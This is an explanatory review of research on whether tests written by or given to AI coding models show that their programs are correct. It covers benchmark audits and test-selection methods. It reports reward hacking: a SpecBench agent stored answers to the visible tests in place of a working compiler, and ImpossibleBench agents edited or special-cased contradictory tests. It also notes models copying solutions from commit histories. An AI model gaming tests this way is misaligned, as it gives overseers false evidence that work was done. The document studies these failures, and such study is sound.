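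Suppose 30% of a model's leap-year programs check only divisibility by 4, the rest are correct, and the years from 1 to 9999 are equally likely. Two randomly chosen programs include one of each kind with probability 0.42, and a correct and an incorrect program disagree on 0.75% of years. Incoherence, the chance that two random programs disagree on a random year, is therefore 0.315%. The error rate must be at least half that, or about 0.158%, and it is actually 0.225%. If all the programs check only divisibility by 4, they never disagree, so the lower bound is zero even though the error rate is 0.75%.

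Agreement among programs therefore doesn't prove that they are correct, though it may be evidence. To measure how strong that evidence is, Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task, which were run on 1,000 generated inputs. The programs disagreed on 66% of the HumanEval tasks and 69% of the MBPP tasks where at least some outputs were wrong. On the remaining tasks with wrong outputs, there was no visible disagreement.

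| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs, all tasks | 11% | 30% |
| Wrong outputs, tasks with no disagreement | 5% | 19% |

Agreement roughly halved the error rate on HumanEval and reduced it by more than a third on MBPP. But when all the programs agreed on an MBPP task, nearly one output in five was still wrong. Unclear task descriptions or mistakes in the reference solutions may explain some of these errors, since Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that such collections can contain both.

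Writing more programs reveals more errors, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs exposed 40% of the faulty tasks, at a cost of about $2 for the whole collection. Ten exposed 72% for about $9, and fifty exposed 81% for about $44. Setting the model to give more varied answers also helped. Increasing the number of inputs from 1,000 to 10,000 raised detection on MBPP by only three percentage points.

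Valentin and colleagues write that the method never gives a false alarm. This is true if the specification allows exactly one output for each input, as their definitions assume. If a function may return its results in any order, two correct programs can disagree. Even when only one output is allowed, a disagreement shows that one of the two programs is wrong, but not which one.

### Choosing among candidates

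A model's own tests can help choose among several programs it has written. CodeT (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has the same model write many programs and many tests, then runs every program on every test. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. It then selects a program from the highest-scoring group.

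Suppose a model writes six leap-year programs and five tests: (2023, false), (2024, true), (2000, true), (1900, false) and the false test (1900, true).

| Rule in the program | Tests passed | Programs | Score | Programs, second case | Score, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 4 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Every fourth year | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| No century years | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

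In the first case, CodeT chooses a correct program despite the false test, because more programs follow the right rule than the wrong one. In the second case, one program has switched from the right rule to the wrong one, and CodeT chooses a wrong program. Since the first two groups pass the same number of tests, the choice depends entirely on which reading of the task is more common. The method therefore works well against mistakes that few programs share, but poorly when most of them misread the task in the same way.

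ConVerTest, a later method in Chu and colleagues' survey, uses a similar score to decide which tests to keep. It treats a program from the highest-scoring group as the reference and removes tests that contradict it. On two collections of tasks, this step raised the share of valid tests by 7 to 39 percentage points and lowered coverage or mutation score by at most two points.

Better tests should make the choice less dependent on majorities. Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained models to write such tests in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026). One model learned to write both programs and tests for contest problems with known solutions. At first, the researchers rewarded a test if the known solution passed it and the model had not copied it from the problem description. Once about three quarters of the tests met this standard, they showed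 the model a wrong program from its own recent attempts and rewarded a test only if the known solution passed it and the wrong program failed it.

If the wrong program for the leap-year task checks whether the year is divisible by 4, the test (2024, true) earns a reward in the first stage only, (1900, false) earns one in both stages, and (1900, true) earns none. A weak model almost never produces a test that earns the second-stage reward, so without the first stage it would have nothing to learn from. In other experiments, showing the model faulty code made its tests worse, but here the model earns no reward for copying the fault into the expected answer.

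Xu and colleagues evaluated a small model with seven billion parameters on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. For each problem, the model wrote 32 programs and one test for each program. The researchers then used these tests to select one of the 32 programs, in some cases along with the public example tests that come with the problems.

| Share of problems solved | Before training | After training |
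|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 28.6% | 37.0% |
| Selected with the model's own tests | 43.0% | 48.8% |
| Selected with public tests and its own | 46.2% | 54.8% |

Before training, the public tests alone gave 46.0%, so the model's own tests added almost nothing. Training only the test writer also improved selection in a smaller model, which suggests that the gain came from better tests as well as better programs. The method needs known solutions only during training.

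### Ranking candidates and certifying one program

A test suite can rank candidates correctly as long as correct programs pass more tests than wrong ones. A test that every candidate passes, such as (2024, true), doesn't affect the order, and neither does an incorrect test that every candidate fails. Both matter to a reviewer who must accept or reject a single program, because the easy test makes the suite look larger without adding evidence and the incorrect test makes a correct program fail.

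Xu and colleagues prove a bound that makes the difference precise. Let α be the probability that a test is false, and let δ be the probability that a test is valid and a given wrong candidate fails it, taking the wrong candidate that is hardest to catch. With N candidates and K independent tests, the program with the most passes is wrong with probability at most

(N − 1) · exp(−K(δ − α)²/2),

provided that δ is larger than α. With 16 candidates, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, it takes 366 tests to bring the bound down to 1%. With only 16 tests, the formula gives a value above 1 and guarantees nothing.

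The proof also assumes that at least one of the candidates is correct. If all 16 are wrong, the procedure still selects one, which may pass most of the tests. The assumption is harmless when the goal is to pick the best available program, but whether any candidate is correct is part of what a reviewer of one program needs to find out.

A method can compare models or programs well and still miss many faults. Valentin and colleagues ranked 16 models by how often each model's programs agreed, and this ranking nearly matched the ranking by correctness, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. The same measure missed about a third of the faulty tasks. Xu and colleagues used the trained model's own tests to select programs, which raised the share of solved problems from 37.0% to 48.8%, but the selected program was still wrong more than half the time.

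Comparing several candidate programs can help a reviewer who cares about only one of them, because each difference in output gives the reviewer a specific input to check. If one leap-year function returns "true" for 1900 and another returns "false", the reviewer can look up the year in an almanac and use the answer as a test, which one of the two functions will fail.

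## What happens to code that has passed its visible tests

Another way to judge a passing result is to take programs that have passed their tests and check how many are wrong, by running more tests or having people read the code. Several recent studies did this with programs ranging from a few changed lines to an operating system. In most of them, people or benchmark designers supplied the tests, so the results apply only partly to models that write their own.

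### Features that work alone but not together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The reference solutions are between 1,500 and 110,000 lines long. For each task, the agent received a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, which it could run many times as it revised its program. The researchers then ran a held-out suite that averaged 93 tests per task.

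Each visible test checks one feature, while the held-out tests combine several. For a database, separate visible tests check that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a held-out test uses all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference solution passes both suites. The gap is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of held-out tests passed.

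Almost all the agents' final programs scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, whichever model wrote them, but their held-out scores varied widely. The agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of 43 to 48 points between visible and held-out scores under three different ways of searching for a solution. Weaker models had larger gaps on average. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

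The gap also grew with the size of the task, measured in lines of the reference solution. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in size. Size is a poor predictor for any single task, because the fitted line explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

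Four programs from the study show how little the visible score can reveal:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Earlier C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Database with a separate handler for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler that Claude wrote for another project | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The first compiler recognises each visible test program and prints a stored answer instead of compiling it. The agent got the answers by running the tests through an existing compiler and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but the search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

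### Reward hacking or honest failure

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the gap a measure of "reward hacking", which means raising a measurable score without achieving the goal behind it. They argue that any gap shows that the agent gamed the visible tests, because a program that meets the specification would pass both suites. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a program can also fail the held-out tests when the agent tried to build the whole system and did not succeed.

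Even an honest author can write code that scores higher on visible tests than on held-out ones. Suppose each feature of a program behaves correctly in 95% of the situations that a test can create, independently of the others. A test of one feature then passes 95% of the time, but a test that needs five features passes only 77% of the time (0.95^5). If the author repairs every fault that the visible tests reveal, the visible score rises to 100%, but the score on held-out tests that need five features may hardly change, which leaves a gap of around 20 points.

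The researchers' reading of the programs supports this explanation in most cases. They found that deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare, and that many more programs had features that worked separately but could not share information. The database in the table could join two tables and could group rows, but its grouping code did not recognise columns that came from a join. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues write that this was not deliberate reward hacking, although the name they give the measure suggests that it was.

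*BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark of 56 backend services (the parts of applications that run on a server), also found that few of the services agents wrote were fully correct. The services often handled many kinds of request correctly but broke one required rule or failed to update a related record.

The last compiler in the table is another reason to doubt the label. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, and the compiler's developers never used the SpecBench tests. A different suite of more than 900 C programs, all valid, guided its development, and it passed that suite. It still shows a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepts invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. This is the familiar problem of a suite that lacks one kind of input, and nobody gamed the tests.

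An earlier version of the study, reprinted as an appendix, has the same problem of interpretation. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and in 73.8% of cases a program ran faster by itself without speeding up the training of a full model. Some agents may have exploited the measurement, but a program that takes up a tiny part of the training time can also become much faster without noticeably shortening the total.

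A database may fail on combined queries because the agent could have built the combinations but had no reason to, or because the task was too hard for it. The reason matters less to a reviewer who must accept or reject the program, since the database is equally wrong either way, but it does affect the choice of remedy. Adding tests of combinations should help in the first case, while in the second, more tests will mainly reveal the failure.

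SpecBench reports mixed results from adding tests of combinations to the visible suite. The gap for one database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three of them. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

### What carries over to an author's own tests

SpecBench gave its agents the visible tests and deliberately limited those tests to single features. The size of the gap therefore does not estimate how much a model's own suite overstates the quality of its program. A model that writes its own tests might include combinations of features, which would make its suite stronger than the one in the experiment. It might also omit combinations or get the expected answers wrong, an error the agents could not make with supplied tests.

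In SpecBench, revising each program until it passed left nearly every program with almost the same score on the visible tests, and this would happen whoever had written them.

All of the final programs for Sion and April's small services passed both the visible and hidden suites, so there was no gap. These programs were much smaller than the ones in the other experiment, and a newer model wrote them, so either difference could explain the result. Together, the two experiments are consistent with the idea that visible tests mislead most when a program has many parts that must work together.

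### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) can show whether an agent chooses to satisfy the tests at the expense of the specification, which a gap between two suites cannot. The researchers took existing programming problems and changed the tests to contradict the written description. They told the agents that the description took priority and not to modify the tests.

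A correct program must fail a false test, just as a correct leap-year function fails the test (1900, true), because 1900 was not a leap year. The researchers know which tests are false, so if a program passes one, they can conclude that the agent either wrote a wrong program or interfered with the tests.

The models, all from 2025 or earlier, often passed such tests when they worked on large repositories, but much less often on small, self-contained problems. Stricter instructions and hiding the tests both reduced the rate. Letting the agent stop and report the contradiction also reduced it for some models. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

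These rates show that some agents will depart from an explicit specification to pass tests, but they do not measure how often this happens in ordinary work, where tests and specification usually agree. An agent that writes its own tests can instead resolve a conflict by changing the test's expected answer.

### Passing a project's own tests

A wrong program can pass the tests even if its author never saw them. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three models redo 212 changes that people had made to eight open-source C projects. Of these, 187 fixed a bug and 25 added a small feature. Each change affected one function, and the median bug fix was four lines long. For each change, the models received the developer's description and the relevant file, and had one attempt.

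The researchers inserted each model's version into the project and ran the project's existing test suite where they could. Two doctoral students then independently judged every version by comparing it with the human change and tracing what it would do on inputs that trigger the bug, and they agreed in every case.

Seven of the projects had test suites, and the researchers could run them for up to 157 of the changes. The table compares the number of versions that passed with the number the students judged correct in the same seven projects. Even if every correct version passed, the remaining passes must have come from incorrect ones. The last column gives this minimum.

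| Model | Versions that passed | Versions judged correct | Passing versions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 124 | 60 | at least 64 (52%) |
| Ministral 3 (14 billion parameters) | 84 | 30 | at least 54 (64%) |
| Qwen3-Coder (30 billion parameters) | 77 | 43 | at least 34 (44%) |

FFmpeg, a large program for processing audio and video, is the extreme case. All 56 of the GPT-4o versions that were run through its test suite passed, but the students judged only 10 of all 75 versions correct, so at least 46 of the 56 were wrong. In eight of the 75 tasks, GPT-4o returned the code unchanged. An unchanged version passes whenever the old code did, because the suite had no test for the bug.

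For GPT-4o, 143 versions compiled and were run against a test suite, and 19 of them failed. If all 60 correct versions passed, which is the most favourable assumption, then 64 of the 83 incorrect ones passed too. A correct version was then only about 1.3 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, so passing was weak evidence of correctness.

People wrote all these tests, and the models could not have adapted their code to them by trial and error. The code passed because developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. A suite can protect a project's existing behaviour well without testing whether a new change does what it should. The models are old or small, so Chong and colleagues' success rates are out of date, but the gaps in the suites do not depend on the model. A reviewer can quickly check for a missing test by running the suite on the code from before the change. If the suite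 passes there too, none of its tests demonstrates the fix.

### Tests that agents write while they work

Agents often write their own tests during a task. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these tests improve the result, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. The benchmark counts a problem as solved if the agent's change passes that problem's hidden tests.

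The six models differed greatly in how often they wrote test files, but the models that wrote them more often did not consistently solve more problems. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 83.6% of the problems and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

A comparison between models can't show what the tests contribute, because the models differ in other ways. The researchers therefore reran four models with changed instructions, asking two to write at least one new test file for each problem and telling the other two not to write any.

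| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write tests | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write tests | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 points |

None of the changes is statistically significant. The instruction did change behaviour, since GPT-5.2 wrote tests for 466 problems where it had written none before. It solved 27 problems it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Each model attempted each problem only once under each instruction, so these differences may just be the usual variation between runs.

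The tests may still be useful. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek both solved slightly fewer problems when they stopped writing tests, and the intervals are consistent with a loss of about six points for either model. Agents in every condition could still run the project's existing tests or try out code without saving it to a file. Some of the old and new runs also used different software versions. But the experiment should have detected any large effect of writing test files on these problems. The effect on token use was clearer, as Kimi K2 Thinking read 49% fewer tokens per problem when it did not write test files.

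One reason for the small effect may be that many of these files hardly test anything. In the files from five of the models, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions. A printed value helps the agent see what the code does, but a file that only prints values has no oracle, so it passes even if the values are wrong.

The agents' test results were also a weak sign of whether they had solved a problem. Commands that ran these files ended with an error about 20% of the time on problems the agents solved and about 21% of the time on problems they did not. These figures cover all runs, including early ones, and some errors came from the environment. The study does not report how often a change was correct when the agent's final tests passed.

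### The tests that reach a repository

Many of those files are temporary, so the tests that agents submit to a project might be better. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 test files from agents' pull requests with 24,941 from people's. A program searched the Python code for certain patterns without running it. The main comparison used a random sample of agent files equal in number to the human ones.

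| Pattern | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised assertions that check something specific | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| Files with a missing value as an input | 13.4% | 8.3% |
| Files with zero as an input | 27.7% | 11.2% |
| Files with an empty collection as an input | 14.9% | 8.1% |
| Average number of signs of possible flakiness per file | 0.41 | 0.30 |

The comparison between agents' tests and people's is much weaker than the number of files suggests. It appears to show that agents test unusual inputs more often and write assertions of similar quality, but the program did not properly classify the plain "assert" lines that many Python developers use, as in the leap-year example. It recognised assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the agents' files. Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates a direct comparison of the assertions. The other rows may also be distorted,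 if the human files contain fewer tests that the program could analyse.

Another of the study's results, that neither group ever tested a negative number, is probably an artefact. The study calls this a blind spot, but its search program looked for the constant −1, which Python's parser represents as a minus sign applied to the number 1, so the search could not have found it.

The last row counts features such as random numbers and access to files, which can make a test flaky but often have a legitimate use. Jhanglani and colleagues planned to run a sample of such tests 100 times each but report no results from those runs.

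The finding about inputs is plausible, at least for values that any tester would try. But the study does not show whether the expected answers are right, since checking them would require knowing what each program should do.

### Errors in curated suites

Several of these experiments used hidden tests as the standard of correctness, but hidden tests can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a clean collection of 500 problems, chosen from 1,699 that software engineers had reviewed, with three engineers to each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious defects in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

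In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One problem is to build a tool that draws diagrams of Python code showing its declared types. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests checked behaviour that nobody had asked for. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

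The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to all 500. The 82 defective problems show that at least 16% of the whole set is defective. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells models that had failed these problems, but it published examples that anyone can check.

The audit also found that a model may know what the hidden tests check if it saw the project during training. The tests for one problem require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not mention. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced the parameter, and reasoned that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A pass on such a problem partly measures what the model remembers about the project.

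OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers counted 249 in a separate review. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

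Most of the defects OpenAI describes make correct programs fail, but the second audit also found tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The agent-assisted review listed this as the main defect in 4.1% of the tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. They disagreed more about this defect than about any other. This defect is harder to see because someone has to think of the behaviour that the tests do not check.

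The audits probably undercount tests that accept wrong solutions. The first examined only problems that a strong model often failed, and such tests make a problem easier to pass, so those problems were unlikely to be among the 138. In the second, an automatic filter that looked partly at failed attempts chose 286 tasks for closer review, and nobody reports a similar review of the other 445. These tests are also easier to miss because usually nobody looks when a wrong program passes, whereas a correct program that fails gives its author a reason to complain about the test.
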